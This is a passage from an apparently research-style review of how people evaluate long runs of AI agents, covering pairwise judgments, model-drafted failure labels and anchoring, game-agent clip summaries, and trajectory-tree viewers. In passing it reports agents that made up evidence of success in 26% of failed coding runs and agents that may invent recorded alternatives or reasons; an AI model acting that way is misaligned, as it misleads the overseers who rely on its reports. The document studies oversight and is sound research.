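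Annotators who compare two runs may still be swayed by the results. Suppose two agents try the same task, each is equally likely to have a good or a poor plan, and only one succeeds. Under the invented success rates from the first section, the successful agent has the better plan 60% of the time and the worse plan 4% of the time. In the other 36% of cases, the plans are equally good or equally poor, and the difference in results is luck. An annotator who must choose a winner will probably pick the successful run, and would then mistake luck for better strategy more than a third of the time. Annotators should therefore be able to rate the plans as equal, even when the results differ.

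Evidence from aesthetics gives some support to pairwise comparisons over single ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, annotators' rankings correlated with the group's consensus at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated items singly. But annotators who declared more ties tended to agree less with the consensus, so allowing ties has a drawback. Comparing two long runs also takes much longer than comparing two pictures, and an annotator who has forgotten the first run by the end of the second may judge by the result instead.

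In *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026), two annotators ranked written plans on seven separate measures. They also rated, on a seven-point scale, how closely a plan matched a reference plan, based partly on how many steps the two had in common. A reference plan gives annotators a standard, which would help someone who doesn't know the supplier portal. But a good plan could get a low rating because it shares few steps with the reference.

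Asking annotators to choose between two runs seems the most promising format for telling a poor plan from a hard task. Annotators could be allowed to declare a tie and asked to write a note on what the better agent did differently. As with repeated runs, this helps only if the agents try different approaches. Researchers could ensure this by including a run with a plan they already know to be good, though they may have to produce one themselves.

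## Failed coding runs labelled from a model's draft

Reading long runs takes so much time that some researchers have a language model read them first. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Failure as a Process* for coding agents that work at a command line. They are a different group from the one behind *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. They used 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that tests only the final state of the computer. Seven models attempted each task in three scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. This gave 1,794 complete runs with more than 63,000 steps in total. Of these runs, 1,184 failed, with a median of 27 steps and a mean of 42.

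Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run and cited evidence for them. Two of four human annotators then independently read the complete run, checked the evidence and decided on every label. They settled disagreements by discussion.

### Error, lock-in and first visible sign

The annotators marked up to three steps in each failed run:

- The decisive error is the one that determined the eventual failure. Annotators chose it in hindsight, and it didn't have to be the agent's first error.
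- Lock-in is the point after which the agent never correctly recovered.
- The first visible sign is the first step at which something observable, such as an error message or a failed check, exposed the problem. Some runs have no such step, and in others it comes before lock-in.

In one run, an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it tried to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6, which the annotators marked as the point of lock-in, it was building the site in the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository and got a message that it wasn't in one.

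Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, and half had locked in by about step 12. Among the runs with a visible sign, half had shown it by about step 16. An annotator who starts from the first error message and looks only a step or two back would often miss the decisive error. The steps after lock-in can also look like good work. In 24% of failed runs, the agent spent most of those steps repairing the wrong problem, typically for another 21 steps. In 26%, it made up evidence of success at some point.

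Zhao and colleagues call the gap between the decisive error and lock-in the fix window. Its median is one step, and 39% of runs have no window. (The medians for the two markers are five steps apart, but that isn't the typical gap within a run.) Lock-in records only that the agent did not recover, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show recovery was impossible. There may therefore have been more time to rescue runs than these short windows suggest. In the website run, the agent could perhaps have moved its finished pages into the repository even at step 23.

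The supplier run has the same problem. An annotator could put lock-in at step 3, long before the agent's last chance to use the export button. Every page opens normally, so there may be no visible sign before the agent runs out of steps.

To test whether lock-in could be noticed as it happened, the researchers gave another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2,659 partial records from 600 runs without telling it how the runs ended. The model recognized 18.2% of the cases that were past lock-in when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. The requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them, raising the share recognized from 3% to 22%. Annotators probably also need a clear statement of the task's requirements to notice that a plan leaves something out.

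The low detection rates are partly due to how "locked in" is defined. Two agents can be in the same position at step 6, but only the one that later fails to notice its mistake counts as locked in. No human annotators took this test, so we don't know how much better people would do.

### Failures with a reasonable strategy

Annotators also recorded why the decisive error happened, which helps more directly to distinguish a poor plan from a hard task. They attributed 57.9% of failures to information that the agent had but ignored, forgot or misread, 32.8% to a lack of knowledge or ability, and 9.4% mainly to obstacles in the environment. For example, one agent saw a message that the program `sudo` was not installed, concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder, and then built everything in the wrong place. A competent agent could have avoided that mistake, so the difficulty of the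 task is not a good explanation for it.

One of the nine specific causes, "capability limitation", applies when the agent chose a reasonable strategy but carried it out badly, so an annotator has to judge the strategy reasonable before using the label. It accounts for 8.8% of failures. There is no matching label for a poor strategy carried out well, so the supplier run would have to go under something like "ignored signal" or "premature action".

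Another 24% of failures came from a knowledge gap, which could mean the agent was weak or the task was hard. The dataset has up to 21 attempts at each task, which could help distinguish the two, but the researchers compare root causes only across models and scaffolds, not by task difficulty.

### Two reviewers and one draft

The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83 for the root cause and at least 0.94 for each of the three markers. The students who labelled *LongRCA Bench* agreed far less often. The runs they labelled were much longer, but there are two other reasons not to compare the figures directly.

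The kappa for the markers is weighted, so two annotators who choose nearby steps get partial credit. The paper doesn't give the weights. If it used the common version, which penalizes the square of the distance, and the labels had a standard deviation of 12 steps (an invented but plausible figure), two annotators could be four steps apart on every run and still score 0.94. That level of agreement would be enough to show that errors tend to come early, but not to measure a fix window of one step.

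The second reason is that both annotators had seen the same draft. Suppose that two annotators working alone each find the right step in 60% of runs, and that their mistakes are independent and fall on different steps. They agree on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of runs. Now give both a draft that is also right 60% of the time. Each adopts the draft's step in 80% of runs, whether or not it is right, and otherwise relies on their own reading. Both adopt it in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of runs, and then they always agree. In the other 36%, they agree only when both are right:

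agreement = 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.77

The annotators agree more than twice as often when they start from the model's draft, but each of them still mislabels 40% of runs. If they had labelled the runs without seeing the draft, they would have disagreed on 64% of them, and readers would have known that many labels were wrong.

Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the annotators changed the draft labels. If they changed a third of them, they were clearly checking the drafts. A figure of 2% could mean either that the drafts were excellent or that the annotators mostly accepted them without much checking. The study also had no group that labelled runs without a draft. Zhao and colleagues give no annotation times or costs, although they say that fully manual annotation would have been prohibitively expensive.

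*Beyond Final Answers* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often a person and a model differ. Its human reviewers looked for invented information in agents' work on industrial tasks without seeing a model's verdict, to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. They agreed with the model on 64.9% of runs in one group and 59.7% in another. Opus 4.6 may have been more accurate on coding runs, but even a much better draft would need many corrections across 1,184 failures.

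Some evidence also suggests that models are unreliable at choosing the step. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares such labels with measurements of how the chance of success changed during a run. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model than the one that wrote the drafts, found no mistake in 11 of 30 failed runs. For most of the marked steps that could be tested, the chance of success didn't change. Opus 5.5 also gave exactly the same answer as each of four other models on only 6 to 19 of 40 runs. If drafts vary this much, annotators given another model's draft would often start from a different step.

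### Judging a critique

*Counsel* does report how often annotators rejected a model's critiques. Its three annotators, each with more than ten years' experience in data science, reviewed models' critiques of 225 customer-service and data-analysis runs. They marked each critique as "spot on", as identifying the right place but giving a poor reason, or as one the model should not have made.

| Annotators' verdict | Critiques | Share |
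|---|---|---|
| Spot on | 555 | 49% |
| Right place, poor reasoning | 289 | 26% |
| Should not have flagged | 287 | 25% |

The annotators rejected 13% of one judge's flags and 41% of another's, so they were evidently not just approving what they saw. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.78, but it comes from only 15 runs that all three annotators labelled, or about 75 critiques at the dataset's average of five per run.

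This level of agreement is weak evidence that the same people would find the same errors on their own. An annotator judging a critique has a step to look at and an argument to test, while an annotator reading an unmarked run has to notice that something is wrong and then decide which of several problems matters most.

Annotators who start from a model's work can accept a false alarm or overlook a problem the model missed. The second mistake is harder to avoid because a missing alert gives people no cue to look again, as *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) points out. *Counsel* measures only how often flags were right. Its annotators skipped runs in which no judge had flagged anything, and nobody asked them to search the unflagged steps.

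The published counts still show that such omissions happened. In the 40 data-analysis runs, annotators accepted the location of 48 flags from one judge and 34 from another. Each judge could flag a step only once, so the second judge missed at least 14 faulty steps that the first one found. An annotator who saw only the second judge's critiques would have had no prompt to look at those steps.

A poor plan is particularly easy to miss in this format. The judges examined one step at a time, using only the record up to that point. Their instructions told them to flag inefficient steps, so a judge might have flagged some of the supplier agent's page visits. But no judge was asked to assess the whole approach, and an annotator could have agreed with every critique without considering it.

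### Experiments with and without suggestions

No published experiment seems to have compared annotators who label agent runs from a model's draft with annotators who label them without one. The web study in which annotators changed their labels after reading a verifier's reasoning had no comparison group. But experiments on other material show that people move towards a model's suggestions.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 online workers assigned themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, to short quotes from community conversations. Five workers labelled each quote, with or without suggestions from GPT-4. Without suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87%. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance.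 Workers who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident.

The workers' labels moved towards those of whichever model they had been shown. Schroeder and colleagues measured how well a model's labels matched the workers' by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both extra and missing labels. GPT-4's score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when workers had seen its suggestions, and Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when they had seen Llama's. The workers may have recognized good suggestions, but that doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the two models' labels matched each other at only 0.62. The themes have no clear right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the labels got worse. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) reports a similar effect for explanations. People who saw a model's explanations agreed more with its labels and with one another.

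Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment to reviewing an agent run, reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They planted 48 faults in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines and had 29 experienced developers carry out 72 reviews. The developers worked from scratch in a third of the reviews and started from a GPT-4 review in another third. In the rest, they started from a review that named every planted fault, and they were told a machine had written it.

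The developers kept an average of 89% of the problems that GPT-4 had raised. They also searched less widely, commenting on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 when they worked from scratch. They found a median of 50% of the planted faults with or without GPT-4's review, which already identified 42% on average, so they added few of the faults it had missed. Starting from the review also saved them no time. Developers who started from the perfect review usually reported every planted fault. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites this experiment to warn against trusting such reviews too much.

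People may be worst at correcting errors of judgment in a draft. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of companies' emissions. Participants caught 82% of miscopied numbers but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts. Every participant saw the AI's suggestions, so the study can't rule out that those errors are hard to find without suggestions too. Participants also rejected fewer suggestions when they had to supply the correct value themselves.

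Annotators who reject a draft's decisive error have the much harder task of finding a better step somewhere in the run. They also have to understand what the agent should have done, much as Beck and colleagues' participants had to understand the rules. Both tasks should get harder as runs get longer. However, the annotators in *Failure as a Process* read the complete runs and checked the evidence, and Opus 4.6 is a much stronger model than GPT-4. The draft probably raised their agreement considerably, but it may also have made their labels more accurate.

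Labels made from a draft are riskier when researchers use them to test other models. In *Failure as a Process*, a Claude model drafted the labels, and the monitor being tested was also a Claude model. If both tend to miss the same errors and the annotators don't add them, the monitor will look better than it is. Baltay and colleagues found a possible case of this when 51 school students looked for arthritis in knee X-rays. Help from an AI seemed to raise the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, but those scores used labels from the same source as the AI's training data. When the students were scored against an independent panel's labels, on the X-rays the panel considered clear, their accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance.

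Researchers could avoid some of this by using the model only for navigation, as *LongRCA Bench* did with its summaries, or by showing annotators the draft only after they have given their own answer, as Tufano and colleagues suggest for code review. Annotators would not have to label the whole dataset without the draft. Two annotators could each label 100 of the failed runs this way in a total of 100 hours, at half an hour per run. Comparing those labels with the draft, and with the labels other annotators gave after seeing it, would show how much of the agreement came from the draft.

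## Judging game-playing agents from selected clips

Annotators could also save time by looking at only part of a run. Researchers tried this with game-playing agents before language-model agents were common. They selected short clips from many games, showed them to people and asked how good the agent was. Unlike most researchers who study annotators, they could check the answers, because an agent's average score over many games shows how well it plays.

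In *Summarizing agent strategies*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) argue that an agent should be able to give users a summary of its strategy and its likely behavior in different conditions. The summary can be video clips or text. The agents in these experiments learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. This training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation. The agents never state a plan, so viewers have to infer the strategy from the actions they see.

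### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select the moments when most is at stake. Their agents estimate a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, which is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action. The importance of a situation is the gap between its best and worst actions:

importance of s = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

In an empty corridor, going left or right makes little difference, so the importance is close to zero. Next to a ghost, a wrong turn ends the game and the importance is high. The program builds a summary as the agent plays 50 games:

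1. It calculates the importance of each situation the agent meets.
2. It adds the situation to the summary if there are fewer than five so far. Otherwise, it replaces the least important one if the new one is more important.
3. It saves a clip of 40 consecutive situations, ending ten after the important one, so that viewers can see the context.
4. It ignores the next 50 situations, so that clips don't overlap.

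Suppose, for example, that the summary has room for only two clips and the agent meets these three situations in order (the values are invented):

| Situation | Best action | Worst action | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ghost is close behind | 310 | 20 | 290 |
| A power pill is within reach | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Another ghost is close behind | 300 | 50 | 250 |

The first two situations fill the summary. The third replaces the one with the power pill because it is more important, so viewers see two escapes from ghosts and never learn what the agent does with a power pill.

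Amir and Amir's second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, avoids this by comparing each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary. It compares the second ghost escape with the first and leaves it out because it scores lower, 250 against 290. The summary then contains one escape and the power pill.

### Choosing the better Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir trained three agents to play a version of Pac-Man for different lengths of time. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched clips of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose one to play for them. They earned ten cents each time they picked the better one.

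In the first experiment, 40 people compared all three pairs of agents using three kinds of clips: highlights, random moments, and the first moments of play, which are what people would see if they watched from the start until they ran out of time. The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with highlights as with the first moments, and 2.4 times as high as with random moments. For example, if people chose correctly half the time with first moments, they would do so 92% of the time with highlights. If they chose correctly half the time with random moments, the figure for highlights would be 70%. The advantage over random clips was significant only for the middle and best agents.

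The first moments misled participants most when they compared the worst agent with the best, which should have been the easiest pair to tell apart. Amir and Amir think this is because the best agent took more risks early on. One participant predicted that its risky turns would end its game before the other agent's. Someone who reads only the first 20 steps of an agent run could similarly mistake a risky start for a poor plan.

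The second experiment, with 48 people, replaced the clips of first moments with diverse clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. For the two weaker agents, the hardest pair, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with the diverse clips as with the basic highlights. The other two pairs showed no significant difference. Both versions beat random clips overall.

When participants explained their choices between the weaker agents, they often mentioned a single event, such as a clip in which a ghost catches the worst agent. This led them to the right answer, but a good player sometimes gets caught too, and five clips don't show how often an agent gets caught. Amir and Amir suggest that summaries should include how likely each situation is, so that viewers don't give one event too much weight.

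Participants could not tell when their clips were inadequate. In the second experiment, they chose correctly more often with highlights than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

### An expert that looked indecisive

Highlights are less helpful when both agents play well, because the agents may treat the same situations as important and act the same way in them, even if their strategies differ elsewhere. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) addresses this with a method called DISAGREEMENTS, which looks for situations where two agents would act differently.

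One agent, the leader, plays the game. In every situation, the program checks which move the second agent would make. If that move differs from the leader's, the second agent plays on alone for a few moves (five in one game, ten in another), and the program records where it ends up. The program then returns the second agent to the point of disagreement to follow the leader again. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which parts of the game they reach.

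To rank the disagreements, the program compares the positions that the two agents reach. Each agent gives both positions a value from 0 to 1, and the program adds the two values for each position. Suppose the agents give the leader's position 0.9 and 0.7, and the other position 0.4 and 0.3. The importance of the disagreement is then 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9. If the agents had passed a car on different sides but reached the same position afterward, the importance would be zero.

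Amitai and Amir tested the method on 74 people and three agents that play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping on logs. The agents averaged about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. Participants saw either separate highlights of each agent or clips of two agents acting from the same situation.

People who saw highlights struggled to pick the better agent. Several thought the best one was indecisive, apparently because one of its five clips showed the frog hopping back and forth between logs. People who saw disagreements between the agents did significantly better on all three pairs, though part of their advantage may come from seeing both agents on one screen. Each agent's average comes from only ten games, so the ranking of the two weaker agents is not very reliable.

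In a second experiment, 45 people watched agents drive on a motorway and judged which agent showed a trait more strongly, such as keeping its distance. Disagreement clips helped significantly in one of two comparisons, mainly because the highlights happened to show one agent only in the bottom lane, although the other agent was the one rewarded for driving there. Some disagreement clips were misleading too, because an agent rewarded for keeping its distance had an empty lane ahead, so it drove fast and looked less careful than it was.

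### Clips that gave people the wrong ranking

*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) provides the clearest evidence that a selection of clips can mislead. The study used three Frogger agents that were deliberately made different. The first was tuned to play well and reached level 4.6 on average over 2,000 test games. The second saw cars from too far away, was overcautious on the road and reached level 2.0. The third had a penalty for dying in the river that was 50 times as large as the others'. It never tried to cross the river, so it never got past level 1.

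The researchers compared 11 kinds of summary. Most had four clips of about five seconds each. Some showed situations that the agent met often or rarely, and others showed situations that it valued more or less than any situation that could come next. Each participant saw six kinds of summary, with all three agents side by side, and believed the players were human. Participants rated whether each player could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. The analysis covers 77 people.

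The table shows how far participants' ratings of the three agents, relative to one another, differed from the agents' actual performance. Zero means a perfect match and 1 means the greatest possible difference. The researchers compared answers to the first question with the levels reached and answers to the second with the lives lost.

| Clips shown | Can reach advanced levels | Needs help |
|---|---|---|
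| Frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Favourable situations | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Adverse situations | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| One clip of each kind | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence from an adverse to a favourable situation | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The formula behind these figures can exaggerate small differences between average ratings, so the order of the figures matters more than their size. People who saw only frequent situations judged almost perfectly which agents could reach advanced levels, but did worst at judging which ones needed help. The reverse was true of people who saw rare situations. They probably rated the overcautious agent above the best one, since these two agents account for most of the error. Adverse situations made all three agents seem to fail about equally.

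Summaries that mixed frequent and rare situations worked well for both questions, but more varied summaries, with one clip of each kind, gave people a poor idea of the agents' levels. Sequeira and Gervasio think the variety confused viewers, and half of the clips in these summaries showed rare situations or ones where the agent was unsure what to do. A single longer sequence, in which the agent got out of trouble and reached something it valued, did much better. Of these summaries, it perhaps comes closest to showing a strategy, because it shows how one action leads to another.

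Participants also said where each player needed more practice, and the researchers compared these answers with the number of deaths in each part of the game. This answer key is doubtful, because an outcome such as deaths can be a reasonable measure of ability but misleading about where a strategy is weak. The agent that feared the river had no deaths there because it never went in. It usually waited on the grass beside the river until a car hit it or it ran out of moves. Participants who said that it needed practice on the river would have identified the flaw in its strategy, but their answers would have counted as errors.

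### Predicting an agent's next action

People who understand an agent's strategy should be able to predict what it will do in a situation they haven't seen. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 147 people, who each saw examples of an agent's decisions and then predicted nine more.

Lage and colleagues chose two sets of examples, each suited to a different way people might reason. The first was for people who look for the most similar example and copy its action. The second was for people who first infer the agent's goal and then work out how the agent would pursue it.

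In a simulated HIV treatment task, the agent chose among four drug combinations based on six test results, with the medical names disguised. People who saw the similarity examples predicted 45% of its choices, compared with 33% for those who saw the goal examples and 25% for random guessing. Most participants (78%) said they had looked for similar cases.

In the other task, an agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Accuracy was about the same with either choice of examples (38% and 37%), but it apparently depended on how people reasoned. The 20 who described working out the agent's goal got 66% right, compared with 27% for the 11 who described looking for similar tiles. These groups are small, and people who had understood the agent may have found its goal easier to describe. Some participants also inferred a strategy the agent didn't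 have. One thought it was heading for the middle of the screen, although the instructions said it navigated only by colour.

Viewers may need information about an agent's goals that clips don't provide. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked 127 people what driving agents prioritized and 159 people what Pac-Man agents prioritized. In Pac-Man, highlights helped more than randomly sampled clips, but in driving they did not. In both games, still images and bar charts that split an action's value into its sources, such as eating pills and eating ghosts in Pac-Man, helped more than either kind of clip.

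One driving agent, for example, valued speed somewhat more than changing lanes. Of the people who saw only highlights, 26% recognized this, no better than guessing among the three possible answers. With bar charts added to the highlights, 55% did. Yet in driving, people were about equally satisfied with all the kinds of summary.

### Summaries written by a language model

More recently, researchers have had language models describe an agent's strategy in words. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) did this for reinforcement-learning agents in small grid worlds, including three that had to find a key and unlock a door. A program turned everything the agent saw and did into sentences, and GPT-4-turbo summarized the agent's behaviour from the record of 50 games. According to one summary, an agent that could see only nearby squares moved forward until it met an obstacle and then turned.

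Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning checked the summaries. They watched about two minutes of video of each agent they assessed and wrote their own descriptions. GPT-4-turbo's summaries covered 81% of the students' points on average, and the students' ratings supported 82% of its points, with partial matches counting as half. The students all rejected a claim that one agent frequently checked for walls around it. The 82% figure may be too high because the students were partly reviewing a model's claims, like annotators who start from a draft.

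Admoni and colleagues then compared the text with 20 highlight clips in a study of 192 people. After watching a longer video of an agent, 75.5% said the text was better for understanding its overall behaviour. But when participants used either a text or clips to pick the agent out of three short videos, neither format was significantly better for any of the three agents. The lack of a significant difference doesn't establish the abstract's claim that the text summaries "match or surpass" the clips on this task.

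For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident, but not significantly more accurate. Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. GPT-4-turbo wrote the text using only a record of what the agent saw, did and earned, so any reasons it gave were inferences. Readers can therefore be given a plausible explanation that the record doesn't confirm, whereas people who watch a clip form their own impression, which can also be wrong.

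### From many games to one long run

In these experiments, people judged how well an agent plays in general, or what it tends to do. But an annotator of a language-model agent usually has to judge one attempt at one task. The summaries drew on dozens or thousands of games by an agent with a fixed policy, so a program could identify which situations were typical and which were rare. In a single run, a step that happens once might be characteristic of the agent or a fluke.

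HIGHLIGHTS also needs the value of every action, which language-model agents don't normally provide. Researchers could estimate these values by continuing the run many times from each step. But testing two actions at each of 150 steps, with ten continuations per action, would take 3,000 partial runs and still give only rough estimates.

Even with the agent's own values, HIGHLIGHTS could miss a poor plan. Suppose the supplier agent from the first section reaches the portal and values opening the next supplier's page at 0.6, pressing the export button at 0.5 and deleting its notes at 0. The gap between the best and worst actions is 0.6, but it would be about as large at every other step, because an agent with a command line can always do something terrible. Amir and Amir acknowledge that this measure may not make sense when there are many possible actions. Some later studies, including Amitai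 and Amir's, therefore use the gap between the best and second-best actions. Here that gap is only 0.1, because the agent's values don't reflect how serious a mistake it is to pass over the export button, so the program would probably leave out the moment when the agent does so.

Values from another source could solve this problem, but viewers would still lack the context to judge some clips. A five-second clip of a frog under a car needs no explanation, but a clip of the supplier agent opening one page looks like competent work to a viewer who doesn't know that there are 240 suppliers and 200 steps.

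Two of the ideas seem worth adapting. Clips of both frequent and rare moments would show the supplier agent opening a typical page and first seeing the portal, where the export button is visible. Adding a count of each kind of step would reveal most of what is wrong with the plan. Researchers could also stop a recorded run at the portal and ask a second agent what it would do, as in DISAGREEMENTS. If the second agent chose differently, the annotator would see an alternative, as in a comparison of two runs. Researchers would need a way to restore the portal to its earlier state.

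For a single run, the moments still have to be chosen, and a language model will often choose them. Model-written summaries in *LongRCA Bench* already helped students decide where to look. The game experiments suggest that annotators won't notice when the chosen moments are misleading, and that their confidence won't reveal it. Researchers could measure this risk by taking runs whose plans they already know to be good or poor, then showing one group of annotators the selected moments and another the complete run.

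## Trajectory trees and other viewers compared with plain logs

Clips of game-playing agents save time by omitting most of the record, but a viewer can keep the whole run and lay it out so that people find what they need. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Atlas* for research agents, which search the literature, propose hypotheses and run experiments. Their workspace, built at the Allen Institute for AI, shows a run as a tree that includes the directions the agent rejected.

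### Two hours to make sense of a run

Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who used coding agents daily or nearly so. Their typical runs lasted from five minutes to more than 19 hours, and making sense of a finished run took them between 30 minutes and more than two hours. One spent 30 minutes to an hour on runs that had taken the agent half an hour at most, but someone who spends a few hours on a 19-hour run can't be reading all of it.

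All 12 researchers had trouble working out what the agent had decided and why. One found out by accident that an experiment used a sample of 20 instead of 2,000. Another checked that the agent had followed the agreed plan, and only later discovered a coding error that had affected the result. These were execution errors, but other complaints were about strategy. One researcher had seen an agent drop promising hypotheses without giving a reason, and another said that agents pass decision points without mentioning them.

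### Pursued, deferred and ruled out

The tree in Atlas has the research goal at its root, and each other node is one turn by the agent. Runs in the later study averaged 84 minutes and 16 turns, so a node covers about five minutes of work. Clicking a node opens a card that describes what the agent did, what it produced and how the step was supposed to serve the goal.

Each branch shows a direction that the agent pursued, deferred for possible later work, or ruled out for a recorded reason. In an invented example from the paper, an agent studies why language models fail at certain tasks even when they can look up documents. It identifies six directions and pursues three. The tree shows that it dropped one of the others because the available literature left the question underspecified, and the user decides that this direction is worth revisiting.

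The tree can only show alternatives that the agent wrote down, and Atlas's instructions require the agent to write some down. At certain points in each research cycle, the agent must name two or three deferred directions. When it tests an easy hypothesis instead of one that matters more to the goal, it must record the one it passed over and say why. The average run ended with 22 deferred options and six ruled-out ones.

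The agent may have made up some of the recorded alternatives to satisfy the instructions. Suh and colleagues don't report checking whether these were the ones a researcher would have considered. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) treats an agent's own account as something to examine before asking how people read it.

### Fourteen researchers with two runs each

To test Atlas, Suh and colleagues asked 14 researchers for two goals each from their current research and had the agent carry out one run per goal. Each participant reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in a standard workspace, which showed a chat log next to a document viewer. The order varied between participants. The chat log contained the same kind of record as Atlas, including the agent's notes on what it had deferred and ruled out. Participants could ask the agent questions about the run in either workspace.

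They had 20 minutes per run to work through six tasks. One task was to find a decision they would have made differently, or a path the agent had declined, and explain whether its reasoning held up. This is a real judgment of strategy, but the paper doesn't report any scoring of the answers. It reports how participants rated the two workspaces afterwards:

| Median rating | Atlas | Chat log |
|---|---|---|
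| Decision transparency (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Making sense of the outputs (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Workload (0 to 20, lower is better) | 8.8 | 12.0 |

Every participant preferred Atlas for telling what the agent had decided and why. Much of the difference came from the rejected alternatives, which were in the log but often missed by participants. One said a declined path had been "much more difficult to identify" in the chat workspace. With the tree, eight participants treated the unused branches as a list of things to try next. One saw that the agent had proposed four or five hypotheses but tested only two, and chose two of the others for follow-up experiments.

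The finding is based on ratings and comments, and the paper doesn't report how many alternatives people missed in the log. One of the three statements behind the transparency rating is "I could tell which directions the agent considered but did not pursue", which is exactly what the tree shows.

### What the branches add to a judgment of the plan

A plan is good or poor compared with the other plans the agent could have followed, but a log mostly records the one it did follow. A branch in a trajectory tree can show the annotator an alternative, as a second run of the same task can. If the supplier agent's tree had a deferred branch that read "Export button: check later whether the file includes expiry dates", the annotator would see the better plan and could ask why the agent spent 200 steps on the other one.

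The branches could also help an annotator recognize a hard task. The permit run failed too, but its tree would look quite different from the other run's. The town's website was down, so the ruled-out directions might include "older copy of the fee schedule: three years out of date" and "call the town office: no phone access". If the annotator can't think of anything to add, that is some evidence that no better plan was available.

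A tree could mislead an annotator too. If the supplier agent never noticed the export button, the tree would have no branch for it. It might show that the agent had considered emailing all 240 suppliers and ruled it out as too slow. The agent would seem to have weighed its options and picked the best one, so an annotator might rate the plan higher than they would have from the log. The recorded reasons can also be wrong. An annotator might believe a note such as "Export button: needs administrator access" without checking whether the agent ever pressed the button.

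### Where the log did as well

Three of the 14 participants preferred the chat log for keeping their place in the run, because Atlas had more places to get lost. Two of them attributed this to still learning the interface, and all three had rated Atlas at least as high as the chat log for orientation just after using it.

The other objection matters more for judging strategy. Some participants found the two workspaces equally useful for scientific questions, such as whether the findings addressed the research goal or contradicted one another. One said they could read the final documents equally easily in both. Another disagreed with the agent's decision to start by surveying the field, but didn't expect the interface to help decide who was right. So the tree may help people see that the agent made a choice without helping them much to evaluate it.

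All of these results are self-reports about the participants' own topics. Participants were therefore more likely to know enough to judge the agent's choices, but no one checked whether their verdicts on its strategy were correct. Each participant also read a different run in each workspace. The runs in the chat workspace happened to contain more material, averaging 190 papers, hypotheses and other items compared with 151 in Atlas, which may have made the log seem more tiring. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't establish that the tree makes people more accurate.

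The best evidence on accuracy is a single case. One of the six participants who kept using Atlas for about a week had gathered from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to get the dataset it needed.

Evaluations of other viewers also rely on opinions. In *Graph of Trace* (2026), experts rated a graph of scientific agents' runs 4.43 for interpretability, apparently out of 5. They rated raw logs and code 2.51 for usability, which is a slightly different question. *TraceView* (2026) asked five researchers whether its display of program-repair runs was clear and useful.

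### Faster answers about what happened

Four studies did measure how well people performed with a viewer:

- Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, tested a viewer that separates a run into labelled events and shows how long each activity took. They compared it with the Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the same agent.
- Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026), in *Graphectory Viewer*, turned coding runs into graphs. Colours show whether the agent was locating the bug, changing the code or testing it, and repeated actions share a node. The comparison was a command-line viewer.
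- Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding run as a branching diagram with errors in red, against the coding tool's own text display.
- *AgentStepper* (2026) tested a debugger that lets people step through a run and see each change the agent made to the code. The comparison group had log files.

| Viewer | People | Task | With the viewer | With the usual display |
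|---|---|---|---|---|
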